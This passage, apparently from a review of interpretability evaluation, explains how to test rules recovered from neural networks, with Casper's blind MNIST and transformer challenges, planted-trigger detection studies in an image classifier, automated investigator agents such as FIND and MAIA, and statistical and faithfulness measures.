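The other network shows the opposite pattern. The class implied by the rule agrees with the classifier on 99.3% of the images, which would normally count as excellent fidelity. But the concept predictors were right only 56.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. FLUENT chose the correct rule for only 54.0% of the images, against about 47% for picking one of the implied class's two rules at random. Most of the agreement must therefore come from the first factor, which already contains the classifier's answer.

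FLUENT's synthetic images also fall short of the ideal design. Mirhaji and colleagues did not check whether a classifier could use the backgrounds as shortcuts, so even one with perfect accuracy on these images might have learned something other than the six rules.

### Testing the network before judging the rule

An investigator can separate errors of the method from errors of the network by first testing whether the network follows the labelling rule. For each condition in the rule, the investigator generates many near misses that break only that condition, while everything else varies as in the original data. For "contains a red square", one set would have red circles but no red squares, and another would have blue squares but no red ones. It is just as important to test drawings that satisfy the rule in unusual ways, such as those with a small red square.

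The network's error rate on each set of near misses shows which conditions it has learned far more clearly than its accuracy on ordinary data does. In the example with ten conditions, only about five inputs in an ordinary test set of 10,000 could reveal the missing condition, while every input in a set of 1,000 near misses for that condition would reveal it. If a network makes no errors on 1,000 near misses, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate on such inputs is below 0.3%.

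Someone who has seen neither the labelling rule nor these results should then recover a rule from the network. The comparison has four possible outcomes.

| Network on near misses | Recovered rule | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the labelling rule | Matches it | The method worked |
| Follows the labelling rule | Gives different answers | The method failed |
| Breaks the labelling rule | Matches it | The method failed, perhaps because the prior supplied the expected pattern |
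| Breaks the labelling rule | Gives different answers | The method may have worked; compare the rule's answers with the network's |

Without the near misses, the two matches in the table would look alike, and so would the two mismatches.

Near misses test only the conditions in the labelling rule, so they won't reveal whether a network also outputs "yes" for anything striped. Generated examples can help, because a search for a high "yes" score may well produce stripes. If the network outputs "yes" with high confidence for a striped drawing with no red square, that output violates the labelling rule. The investigator can then add stripes to ordinary "no" drawings to see whether they also change the network's output on more realistic inputs.

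## Can the method find a rule that someone else has hidden?

In a blind test, one person builds a secret rule into a network and another tries to recover it. Someone who knows the rule may see it where it is absent, choose a network on which the method works, or adjust the search until the expected pattern appears. A blind investigator can't bias the result towards the right answer in these ways, so a success is stronger evidence for the method.

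A correct answer is stronger evidence when more answers were possible. Someone guessing among eight options will be right one time in eight. Someone who has to name an everyday object without any options, and can think of 200 equally plausible ones, has a 1 in 200 chance of guessing correctly. The chance of guessing four such rules in a row is about 1 in 1.6 billion.

### A secret rule for handwritten digits

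In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two small trained networks and challenged others to work out the rules he had used to label their training data. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he wanted problems the solvers had not picked themselves. In his view, much of the work on reverse-engineering networks had used models and tasks chosen for convenience.

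One network sorts images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two classes called 0 and 1, names that have nothing to do with the digits in the images. Casper revealed that one sentence could describe the rule, that it put about half the images in each class, and that the network classified 95.58% of the test images correctly. He also gave one image, a handwritten "1", as a hint.

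Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge in about 24 working hours, plus some days of further tests. They had the images but not the labels. They started with the activities of the 200 units in the last layer before the class scores, and reduced them for each image to the two numbers that kept most of the variation. Plotted this way, the images formed a V, with those the network put in class 0 at the corner and those it put in class 1 along the two arms.

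They then tried activation maximisation on the difference between the two class scores and on the directions of the two arms, but the resulting images were unclear. They also generated an image for each of the 200 units separately. Most of the clear ones showed either a "1" or its inverse, a dark "1" on a bright background. The units with these images also mattered most for the two arms.

In hindsight, the class image was unclear because a search for a high class 1 score can move towards either a "1" or its inverse, and an image can't resemble both. Generating class 0 images would not have helped either, because every unit that mattered pushed towards class 1. The network outputs class 0 by default when neither pattern is present.

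Heimersheim and Hobbhahn next placed the hint image on their plot, where it was the furthest point along one arm. The furthest real image along the other arm was a handwritten "0", which didn't help them find the rule. Because of the generated images, they also tried the inverted hint image, and it matched that arm perfectly. MNIST contains no inverted digits, so someone looking only at the highest-scoring real images could easily have missed this half of the rule.

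### Two statements of the same rule

To turn this into a rule, they compared each image $x$ with the hint image $r$, whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

$$d(x) = \sum_i x_i \left(r_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This sum is high for images like the "1" and low for images like its inverse. Their recovered rule puts an image in class 0 if $d(x)$ lies between two thresholds, and in class 1 if it lies above or below that range. (The summary of their solution names class 0 for both cases, but this is a slip. The extremes belong to class 1.)

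The rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of the images. It puts about 31,000 of the 60,000 training images in class 1, so a rule that always output "class 1" would have a fidelity of only about 52%.

Casper's labelling rule used the L1 distance to the hint image, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. Images at a small or large distance got the label 1, and those at a medium distance got the label 0. This sounds different from the recovered rule, but it is the same if every pixel of $r$ is either black or white. Where $r_i = 0$, the difference $|x_i - r_i|$ is $x_i$. Where $r_i = 1$, it is $1 - x_i$. One formula covers both cases:

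$$|x_i - r_i| = r_i - 2x_i\left(r_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Adding up all the pixels gives:

$$\sum_i |x_i - r_i| = \sum_i r_i - 2\,d(x)$$

The first term on the right is the number of white pixels in the hint image, which is the same for every $x$. The distance is therefore a constant minus twice the solvers' sum, so a middle range of the distance corresponds to a middle range of the sum. For example, if the hint image has three pixels, (1, 0, 1), and $x$ is (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), the distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 1, and the formula gives 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Handwritten digits have some grey pixels at the edges of the strokes, so for the real hint image the formula is close but not exact.

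The exact labelling rule would agree with the network on about 95.6% of test images, because the network's accuracy is 95.6%. A fidelity of 96.2% is therefore about as high as one could expect from any statement of Casper's rule. It also suggests that the recovered rule fails to predict most of the network's mistakes.

The test was not completely blind because of the hint. Casper regrets giving it because one person used it to find the labelling rule by trying inputs, without examining the network's internal units. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. They seem to have got the general idea of a "1" and its inverse from the generated images, but they got the exact image to measure against from the hint.

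### Causal scrubbing

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also claimed to know how the network computed its answer. In their account, 48 of the 200 units detect the "1", 31 detect its inverse, and the other 121 do nothing.

They tested this by switching off one group of units at a time. Setting the units to zero failed because the detectors for the inverse have a resting activity below zero, so zero already counts as a detection, and almost every image moved to class 1. They instead set each unit to its lowest observed activity. Without the detectors for the inverse, the network did no better than chance on images resembling the inverse, while switching off the "1" detectors hardly affected the results on those images. For images resembling the "1", the results were reversed.

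A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces a unit's activity on one input with its activity on another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the network's answers should not change, even after many such swaps at once. For this network, the permitted swaps were:

- a unit that supposedly does nothing could take its activity from any image
- a detector that should be inactive could take its activity from any other image on which it should be inactive
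- a detector that should be active could take its activity only from an image with a similar value of $d(x)$

With all these swaps made together, the network still gave its original answer for 93% to 94% of the images. The share fell below 93% only when values of $d(x)$ could differ by more than 1% and still count as "similar".

This is good evidence, because a wrong grouping of the units would have mixed up activities that the network needs to keep separate. But the strength of such a result depends on how much swapping the hypothesis allows. A hypothesis that treats no two images as equivalent allows no swaps, and would keep 100% of the answers without explaining anything. Swapping units that are never active also tests nothing, so the evidence comes mainly from the 79 detectors. About 6% of the network's answers still depend on something the hypothesis leaves out.

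### A rule that the network had not learned

Casper's other network is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with a single layer. It takes two whole numbers $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can run all of them. Casper trained it on half the inputs, and it is right on 98.6% of all 12,769.

His labelling rule computes a number $z$, in which a bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise:

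$$z = 3\,[x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}] - 2\,[y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}] + \left(\lfloor x^{1.5} \rfloor \bmod 8\right) - 5$$

If $z$ is below −3 and $x + y$ is below 133, the rule adds 5.5. The label is 1 if the result is at least zero. The "mod 8" term (the remainder after dividing by 8) jumps up and down as $x$ changes. For $x = 16$, the label is 1 only when $y$ is between 2 and 48, while for $x = 17$ it is 1 for every $y$ from 3 upwards.

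Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found nothing like this formula in the network. They described its behaviour with two conditions instead:

$$a_x + b_y > s \quad \text{and} \quad c_x + d_y > t$$

Each of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ is a list with one entry per number, and $s$ and $t$ are thresholds. The network answers 1 if both conditions hold. This description matches the network's answer on 91.5% of inputs. In a causal scrubbing test of how the network combines the two conditions, its accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 94.1%.

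A network that stores separate values for 16 and 17 doesn't need to calculate $x^{1.5}$ or a remainder. It can store roughly how each number behaves and use nearby inputs to label those missing from its training data. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had largely memorised the pattern in compressed form, so nobody could read the labelling rule from it.

They don't regard this as a failure, because their aim was to understand the network, and they didn't expect the labelling rule to improve predictions of what it would do. The rule does improve them, since it agrees with the network on 98.6% of the inputs, more than their own description does. However, it can't predict any of the network's roughly 180 mistakes, and it doesn't show how the network works.

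Casper accepted the solution and agreed that it explained the network well, but he would have liked it also to explain why the network's mistakes cluster near the curved boundaries of the pattern. His main concern is what the result implies for other networks. Many people hope that a trained network contains a short program that researchers can extract and perhaps learn something new about the world from. If networks often just fill in gaps between examples, there may be no such program to find.

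A single network is weak support for such a general conclusion, especially because this one receives every number as a separate symbol and is therefore unlikely to learn arithmetic. The digit network did learn a simple rule. But the number network illustrates that a missing match doesn't necessarily mean the method failed.

Another researcher later argued that the network does follow a coherent procedure. In this account, the network learns for each $x$ whether the answer stays the same or changes once or twice as $y$ increases, and roughly where it changes. Four of the 1,024 units in one layer were enough to reproduce 98.7% of the network's answers. The analysis was not blind, because the researcher already knew the labelling rule, and the proposed procedure had not been tested independently. The two accounts differ considerably, although both fit most of the network's behaviour.

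### Twelve planted rules in a photograph classifier

A planted rule avoids some of this uncertainty, because the person who plants it can check that the network follows it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 rules in the photograph classifier ResNet50. Each rule makes the network give an unrelated answer when a certain trigger is present. Four rules are triggered by a small picture pasted into the photograph, four by a visual style applied to the whole photograph, and four by an everyday object that happens to be in the scene.

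The network followed the rules for pasted pictures in 92% to 98% of test photographs, those for styles in 82% to 100%, and those for everyday objects in only 31% to 43%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

The researchers then tested seven existing methods of generating images. Four were versions of activation maximisation, combining two ways of drawing the image with two kinds of target (the class score or single internal units). The other three searched for a change to a photograph that makes the network assign it to the target class. The researchers added two new methods based on the best of the seven. Each method produced 100 images per rule, and people saw the ten that best met the method's objective.

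A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each rule, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single method brought people above 50% on average. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' page for a later competition, gives the best result as 49%. If those who didn't recognise the trigger guessed, about 42% of people recognised it. People did slightly better with images from all nine methods together than with the best single method, but the difference could be due to chance.

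No method helped people identify the styles. If the group with the best method only guessed on the four style rules, it must have been right about 67% of the time on the other eight. The network followed the style rules far more reliably than the rules about everyday objects, so how reliably a network follows a rule doesn't determine whether people can find it. A style may be hard for the search to reproduce, or people may not recognise it when they see it.

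One version of activation maximisation was among the better methods, but only when it targeted the class score. Images for single internal units were less useful, the opposite of the result with the digit network. Casper and colleagues suggest that many units together usually represent a trigger, and that the units they visualised also responded to irrelevant features. In the digit network, most of the active units showed one of two patterns, so the solvers had little to distract them.

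The same study tested 16 methods that highlight the important parts of a photograph. Although the methods were given photographs that already contained the trigger, most struggled to locate it better than a simple program that marks edges.

The people who took the survey did not know the answers, but the researchers who adjusted the methods did. The survey was also easier than a real search, because the images were aimed at the right class and people chose from a list of options. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn planted rules unusually strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. However, a low score on 12 rules in one survey format does not show that a method is useless.

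### The competition

The same network contained four more planted rules, all triggered by everyday objects, that the 2023 paper did not reveal. From September 2023 to March 2024, anyone could try to name them using any method, with one guess per rule. Entrants knew which class each rule produced. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

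| Entry | What the method produced | Secret rules found |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Generated patches that change the network's answer | 4 |
| Nicolson | A ranked list of words | 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Generated patches, refined by a diffusion model, with captions | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Images from a version of Prototype Generation | 3 |
| Hieu Minh Nguyen | Natural images that change the network's answer when pasted in | 1 |

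These 15 correct answers out of 20 are much stronger evidence than the survey scores, because there were no options to choose from. Four of the five entries found the weakest of the four rules, even though the network followed it in only 17.6% of test photographs.

Both entries that found all four rules compared the altered network with an ordinary one with no planted rules. Nicolson's method estimates how sensitive a class score is to each of a long list of words, and keeps the words that matter more to the altered network than to the ordinary one. Yun's team used a similar comparison to choose among their patches. The report describes no such comparison for the other three entries. Five entries are too few to show that the comparison explains their success, but it would be a large advantage. Somebody investigating a suspicious network may not have a clean copy to compare it with.

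The comparison helps because a class has many normal features that can hide a planted one. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the class score tended to hide subtler triggers behind features the network had learned from ordinary photographs. They replaced the class score with a measure of similarity in direction and rewarded variety among the images, but the problem partly remained. One wrong guess in the competition named an object that people normally associate with the target class, so the entrant had apparently found a real feature of the class instead of the hidden rule.

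In a separate part of the competition, which used new surveys of 100 people, entrants tried to beat the 49% record on the 12 published rules, and Yun's team succeeded. Across the original study and the competition, people identified all the pasted pictures and everyday objects with at least some methods, but the styles remained hard to find. None of the four secret rules involved a style, so a perfect score on them does not show that a method can find one.

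### Language models as investigators

Blind tests with people are expensive, but a language model can take the investigator's place. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides over 2,000 functions with known rules for such tests. Some perform arithmetic or change strings of letters. Others rate how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, or map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital. The language model Vicuna carries out the last two kinds by following hidden instructions.

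The investigator, another language model, can run a function on any input but can't see its code. It chooses inputs, looks at the outputs and then describes the rule. In some tests it first received ten examples, and in others it had only those examples to work from. The table gives the success rates of GPT-4, the best of the four models tested.

| Type of function | Own experiments only | Ten examples only | Examples, then experiments |
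|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden concepts | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Relations, such as country to capital | 78% | 74% | 92% |
| Strings, judged by the description | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Strings, judged by exact results of its code | 23% | not tested | not tested |
| Numbers, judged by its code | 33% | not tested | not tested |

When GPT-4 had only its own experiments to go on, it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often began with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which produce no response if the hidden concept is spiders or a particular newspaper. The ten examples solved this problem because two of them belonged to the concept. But they came from lists that people had written for each function, so somebody who knew the answer had already done part of the search. With a real network, an investigator would first have to find such examples by activation maximisation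 or by searching a dataset.

The scores also depend heavily on the test. For a description in words, another language model chooses which of three examples fits it, so a useless description scores about 33%. This is also why the string descriptions did so well while the code for the same functions reproduced the exact results only 23% of the time. For a relation with an exception, such as "the capital, unless the country is in South America", only two of the ten test questions involve the exception, so a description that omits it can still score 80%. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the investigators often missed this kind of local detail.

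A wrong description can pass *FIND*'s test, as one published transcript shows. The function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 as its input rises from about 4 to 8. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, and the outputs clearly show this drop, but it wrote that the drop happens between −6 and 0. *FIND* scores a numerical description by its squared error on inputs from −128 to 128, divided by the average squared output, and accepts anything below 0.1. The error of GPT-4's code works out at about 0.04, because the function is flat almost everywhere else.

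These results come from models of 2023, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. The weaknesses of the scoring would remain.

### Investigators that can make and edit images

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to image networks with a program called MAIA. In MAIA, a language model that accepts images uses tools to find real photographs that strongly activate part of a network, generate new images, edit them and summarise the results. It can propose a rule, test the rule by changing one feature of an image, and use the result to plan another experiment. Such experiments take much more work than describing the most strongly activating images once. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for naming thousands of internal features, but practical once another method has reduced them to a handful.

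Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a step in which the program checks its own answer. After the investigator proposes a rule, a separate language model describes ten images that should score highly and ten that should not. An image generator draws them, and the network under study scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, the investigator looks at what went wrong and starts again, for up to ten rounds. It usually needed two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about three dollars.

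To test it, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known rules of 18 types, such as a bird detector that prefers birds on beaches. Each model combines an existing object detector with a second network that checks for the extra feature and lowers the score if that feature is missing. This design avoids the difficulty with Casper's number network because the intended rule is built into the program rather than learned in training. It is still uncertain whether the second network recognises a beach the way a person would.

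The researchers measured how often a proposed rule correctly predicted whether each of 20 generated images would score high or low. The predictions improved over the rounds and ended up better than those of a MAIA-style agent without the check. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the self-checking agent keeps working until its rule passes almost the same test. A separate comparison, in which GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true rule, showed a more modest advantage. For models that relied strongly on the extra feature, GPT-4 chose the self-checking agent's description over each of three alternatives about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

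The effect of the check is clearer for rules with two features. The self-checking agent found both features in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five that accepted either. The MAIA-style agent did not find both features in any of the ten.

The self-check is badly suited to rules that contain an "or". Suppose a model gives a high score to benches that are wooden or on a beach, and the agent proposes only "wooden". Its test images of wooden benches score high, and its images of metal or stone benches, mostly in parks and streets, score low. Both results match the proposed rule, so the rule passes and the agent stops. Only an image of a non-wooden bench on a beach would reveal the missing condition, and the agent has no reason to generate one if it is working from the proposed rule.

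The agent also did worse on rules that ran against common associations, such as an apron detector that responds only to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think the language model's expectations limit the rules it considers. Those expectations could also lead it to a correct answer without any experiments. For example, an investigator who knows that a model detects aprons may simply guess "worn by women". Asking the same language model to guess each rule from the class name alone would show how many of the correct answers required investigation.

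A similar doubt applies to a recent test on the brain. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses networks trained to imitate individual neurons in a monkey's visual system to generate descriptions of what those neurons respond to. For V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the descriptions refer to edges at particular angles, fineness of detail, and light against dark. These match what neuroscientists already knew, although the program received no specialist knowledge about V1. But the properties of V1 are standard textbook material, so a language model's training data may well have included them, and the correct answer was never hidden from the model the way Casper's rules were hidden from the people who solved his challenges.

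## How can a recovered rule be tested when the right answer is unknown?

Most real networks don't contain a rule that someone deliberately planted, so a recovered rule can't be compared with a known answer. An investigator can still run the network on any input and compare its output with the rule's. The weakest tests use inputs without selecting them. Stronger tests look for inputs on which the rule is likely to fail, and a formal proof shows that the rule and the network agree on every input of a stated kind.

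All of these tests compare the rule with the model, so none can show that the model is right about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even when a model predicts a phenomenon perfectly and an explanation describes the model perfectly, the phenomenon itself may work differently.

### Fidelity on fresh inputs

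A rule can fit the examples it was derived from and fail on others, so the first step is to measure how often it matches the model's answers on new inputs (its fidelity). But high fidelity is weak evidence for the rule if the model gives one answer much more often than the other, because always predicting the more common answer would also score well.

Suppose the model answers "yes" to 100 of 1,000 fresh inputs. The rule answers "yes" to 50 of those 100 and "no" to all other inputs. The two agree on 50 "yes" answers and 900 "no" answers, a fidelity of 95%, but the rule misses half of the model's "yes" answers. A rule that always answers "no" would have a fidelity of 90%.

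| Measure | Recovered rule | "Always no" |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 95% | 90% |
| Share of the model's "yes" inputs that the rule accepts | 50% | 0% |
| Share of the rule's "yes" inputs that the model accepts | 100% | undefined |
| Average of the fidelities for "yes" and "no" inputs | 75% | 50% |

Of the two shares in the middle of the table, the first detects rules that are too narrow and the second detects rules that are too broad. In an example from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), an internal unit responds to photographs of two dogs and a cat, but not to those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" gets a perfect score on the first share because it fits every photograph that activates the unit, but it does poorly on the second because it also fits the other three. "Dog" gets a perfect score on the second share but loses marks on the first because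 it misses the cat. Only "pet" does well on both. A rule read from generated examples can easily be too broad, like "animal", because the model accepts all of those examples.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making correct descriptions too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including the F1 score and the Jaccard index. Plain accuracy, the counterpart of fidelity, was not among them.

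Weighting the classes equally helps, but a worthless rule still gets 50%, as the GraphTrail method did on one set of molecules. Its rules described only one class, using fragments that matched no molecule. Every molecule therefore fell into the other class, and the rules got that whole class right for free. To expose this, Geng and colleagues also report coverage, the share of a class that the rules still classify correctly after the removal of all invalid fragments. It was 0% for both classes. (They also report that 62% of GraphTrail's fragments for Mutagenicity were valid on average over three runs, which conflicts with their statement that none were.)

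### Sufficiency and necessity

A sufficiency test uses new inputs that satisfy the rule and vary in every other way. If the model rejects some of them, the rule lacks a condition. For example, if the rule is "red" but the model accepts only shapes that are both large and red, it will reject small red shapes. Wang and Shen's nine-motif test was a sufficiency test, since all nine motifs satisfied their proposed rule. Koo and colleagues' global importance analysis is similar, but it measures a change in the score.

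A necessity test takes inputs that the model accepts and changes them until they no longer satisfy the rule. If the model still answers "yes", the rule includes an unnecessary condition or omits another way to get a "yes". Turning the red square into a circle in the coloured-shapes case was a necessity test. Causal scrubbing is a related test for claims about internal units.

A sufficiency test that deletes everything outside the part being tested can fail to distinguish two different rules. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) compares two simple graph classifiers. One accepts any graph with at least one edge, and the other accepts a graph only if every node has an edge. If an investigator takes any graph that both accept and deletes as much as possible without changing the answer, a single edge with its two nodes remains for either classifier.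 Even with these smallest pieces from every such graph, the investigator could not tell the classifiers apart.

The solution is to keep the edge and vary the rest of the graph instead of deleting it all. Adding back a third node without its edges leaves the first classifier's output at "yes" but changes the second's to "no". The edge is therefore sufficient for a "yes" only in the first classifier.

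Azzolin and colleagues also show how a necessity test can go wrong. The rule "has at least one edge" correctly describes their first classifier. Deleting one edge from a ten-edge graph leaves the rule satisfied, so the classifier's answer doesn't change and that edge gets a necessity score of zero, even though the rule is correct. A fair test has to remove all ten edges.

### Near misses and a search for disagreement

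Removing all ten edges changes the graph so much that the model might reject it for many reasons. A near miss tests a single condition much more precisely. It can show that a rule requires five nodes when three are enough for the model, which a comparison with random graphs would probably not show.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, build near misses into their training data. They generate a graph containing triangles or pentagons, then remove one random edge from each of these motifs to make a negative example. This keeps the two classes alike in most other respects, but the negative graphs have slightly fewer edges, and a network might learn to use that difference. Moving each edge elsewhere in the graph, without completing another motif, would keep the number of edges the same.

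To find conditions that the near misses do not cover, one can repeat activation maximisation with the recovered rule as a constraint. One search looks for the highest-scoring input that the rule rejects, and another looks for the lowest-scoring input that the rule accepts:

$$\max_{x:\, r(x)=\text{no}} \left[S(x) - \lambda R(x)\right] \qquad\qquad \min_{x:\, r(x)=\text{yes}} \left[S(x) + \lambda R(x)\right]$$

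As before, $S$ is the score and $R$ is a penalty for unrealistic inputs. If the first search reaches a score in the model's "yes" range, the rule is incomplete.

Suppose an investigator has reduced the earlier rule "(A and B) or C" to just "C". If A and B each occur in one input in 100, independently of each other and of C, they occur together in only one in 10,000. The false rule would have a fidelity of at least 99.99%, and 1,000 random inputs would probably include no counterexample. A search restricted to inputs without C could immediately find an input with both A and B. Likewise, in the earlier case of the self-checking agent, a search for high-scoring benches that are not wooden could have led to the beach.

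The search can still fail because adding A or B alone does not change the score. A program that starts with neither and adds one feature at a time gets no signal that the pair matters, so it would have to try pairs or start from varied inputs. The search can also find counterexamples that don't count, because many image networks give high scores to patterns that look like noise. A counterexample refutes a rule only if it is an input the rule claims to cover.

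### How much zero failures show

If a rule fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ independent random tests reveal no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a rule passes all $n$ tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 300 tests, the failure rate is probably below 1%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

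The bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs. For example, a bound from the randomly invented credit-card clients would have been useless for the real ones. The tests must also be independent, and a thousand edits of the same ten photographs are much closer to ten independent tests than to a thousand.

The bound is also weaker for answers the model rarely gives. If the model accepts 100 of 1,000 random inputs and the rule agrees on all 1,000, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But only 100 of those tests involve accepted inputs, so the failure rate among accepted inputs could be as high as 3%. A search that finds no counterexamples gives no such bound, because it does not draw inputs at random.

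### When the edited input is unrealistic

Deleting part of an input can produce something unlike anything in the training data, and the network may then change its answer because the input is strange. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) found this in *GInX-Eval* when they reduced toxic molecules to the fragments that supposedly made them toxic. The network classified these fragments as non-toxic, although they were valid toxic fragments, and its internal activity for them was closer to that for non-toxic molecules. A sufficiency test would wrongly count the misclassification against the explanation.

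Amara and colleagues tested how badly this can distort the results by scoring three artificial explanations on graphs with known motifs. One marked the true motif, one marked edges at random, and one marked everything except the motif. They kept only the marked edges and measured how much the probability of the correct class changed, with smaller changes scoring better. On graphs made from handwritten digits, the explanation that avoided the motif scored best, and on one artificial dataset the random one did. The explanation that avoided the motif may have scored well partly because removing only a small motif leaves most of the graph in place.

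Their alternative, GInX-Eval, adapts the network to the edited graphs. It removes the marked edges from both the training and test graphs, trains the network further on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The score is one minus that accuracy. GInX-Eval repeats these steps with 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of the edges removed. In a test with house and grid motifs, removing the true motif's edges sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the other edges first had no effect. Without the extra training, accuracy fell in both cases.

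GInX-Eval avoids unrealistic inputs by training the model further, which changes the model. Suppose a network relies on size to label shapes, although colour predicts the labels equally well. If someone makes all the shapes the same size and trains the network further, it can switch to colour and keep its accuracy. Size would then look unimportant, although the original network depended on it. The score measures whether the remaining input is enough to learn the labels, but a recovered rule is supposed to describe the network before the further training.

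Correlations between edges cause another problem. On all but one of the datasets with known motifs, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the true ones. The finding that several popular methods did no better than random marking is therefore weaker evidence against those methods than it seems. Amara and colleagues also warn that the repeated training takes a lot of computation, and they recommend the procedure for validating other measures rather than for routine use.

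Zhang and colleagues train new networks to focus on the parts of a graph that an explanation marks, then test them on graphs with different properties, such as heavier molecules. An explanation scores well if it improves accuracy on those graphs. This may help chemists find what makes a molecule toxic. But an explanation that correctly marked a network's shortcut would score badly, so the test measures agreement with the rule behind the labels more than with the rule the network learned.

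Many evaluations do not account for unrealistic inputs. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, list 19 earlier works on explaining graph networks. By their count, 16 tested sufficiency, but 14 of those, including GNNInterpreter, made no allowance for unrealistic inputs. Only seven tested necessity. One approach that leaves the model unchanged is to redesign the measures. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) does this and shows mathematically that its versions are less sensitive to unrealistic inputs.

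### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Researchers often use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between an explanation and a model, and they have many ways to measure it. Two common measures can contradict each other even if every edited input is realistic. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.6 if feature A, feature B or both are present, and feature C adds 0.3. An input with all three features then has a 0.9 probability of "yes". According to one explanation, A was responsible; according to another, C was.

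| Explanation | Fall in probability if only this feature remains | Fall in probability if only this feature goes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A good explanation should cause a small fall in the first column, which measures sufficiency, and a large fall in the second, which measures necessity. A scores best on sufficiency and C scores best on necessity. Both measurements are correct, but they rank A and C differently because B can replace A and nothing can replace C.

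In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Each can also conflict with a third measure, infidelity, which compares the effects an explanation predicts for small input changes with the actual effects. They trace such conflicts to three choices: which inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In their view, these choices have to be justified by what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. They apply this to the notices in which American lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit. The legal setting supports some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure and leaves others open.

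This is easier to settle for a recovered rule, because its wording makes the claim fairly clear. "If the drawing contains something large and red, the model answers yes" means only that a large red thing is sufficient for a yes. Adding "and only if" means that it is also necessary, so the rule has to pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

Measures of faithfulness often disagree in practice. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) used two measures to classify language models' explanations of their answers to common-sense questions as faithful or unfaithful. The measures disagreed on 36% to 54% of the questions, depending on the model, and on 48% on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. In about two-thirds of the disagreements, only the first measure judged the explanation faithful, so it appears to be more lenient.

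A measure can even rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two language models, one of which should have had more faithful written reasoning according to an outside criterion. All the measures differed significantly between the models, but one measure of necessity reversed the expected ranking. A statistically significant difference is therefore not enough to validate a measure, which also needs testing on cases where the correct ranking is known.

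### Controls on the method

An investigator can also test the procedure that produced the rule by applying it where it should find nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

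The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. Across 300 film reviews, some of the model's internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict this from the activity. An untrained network still passes on information about the words it receives, so finding that information does not show that the network learned to use it.

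*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two controls of this kind, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018 for methods that highlight parts of an input. The first replaces the model's weights with random values, and the second trains a model on shuffled labels. The highlighted parts should change in both cases. If they don't, the method is not explaining what the model learned.

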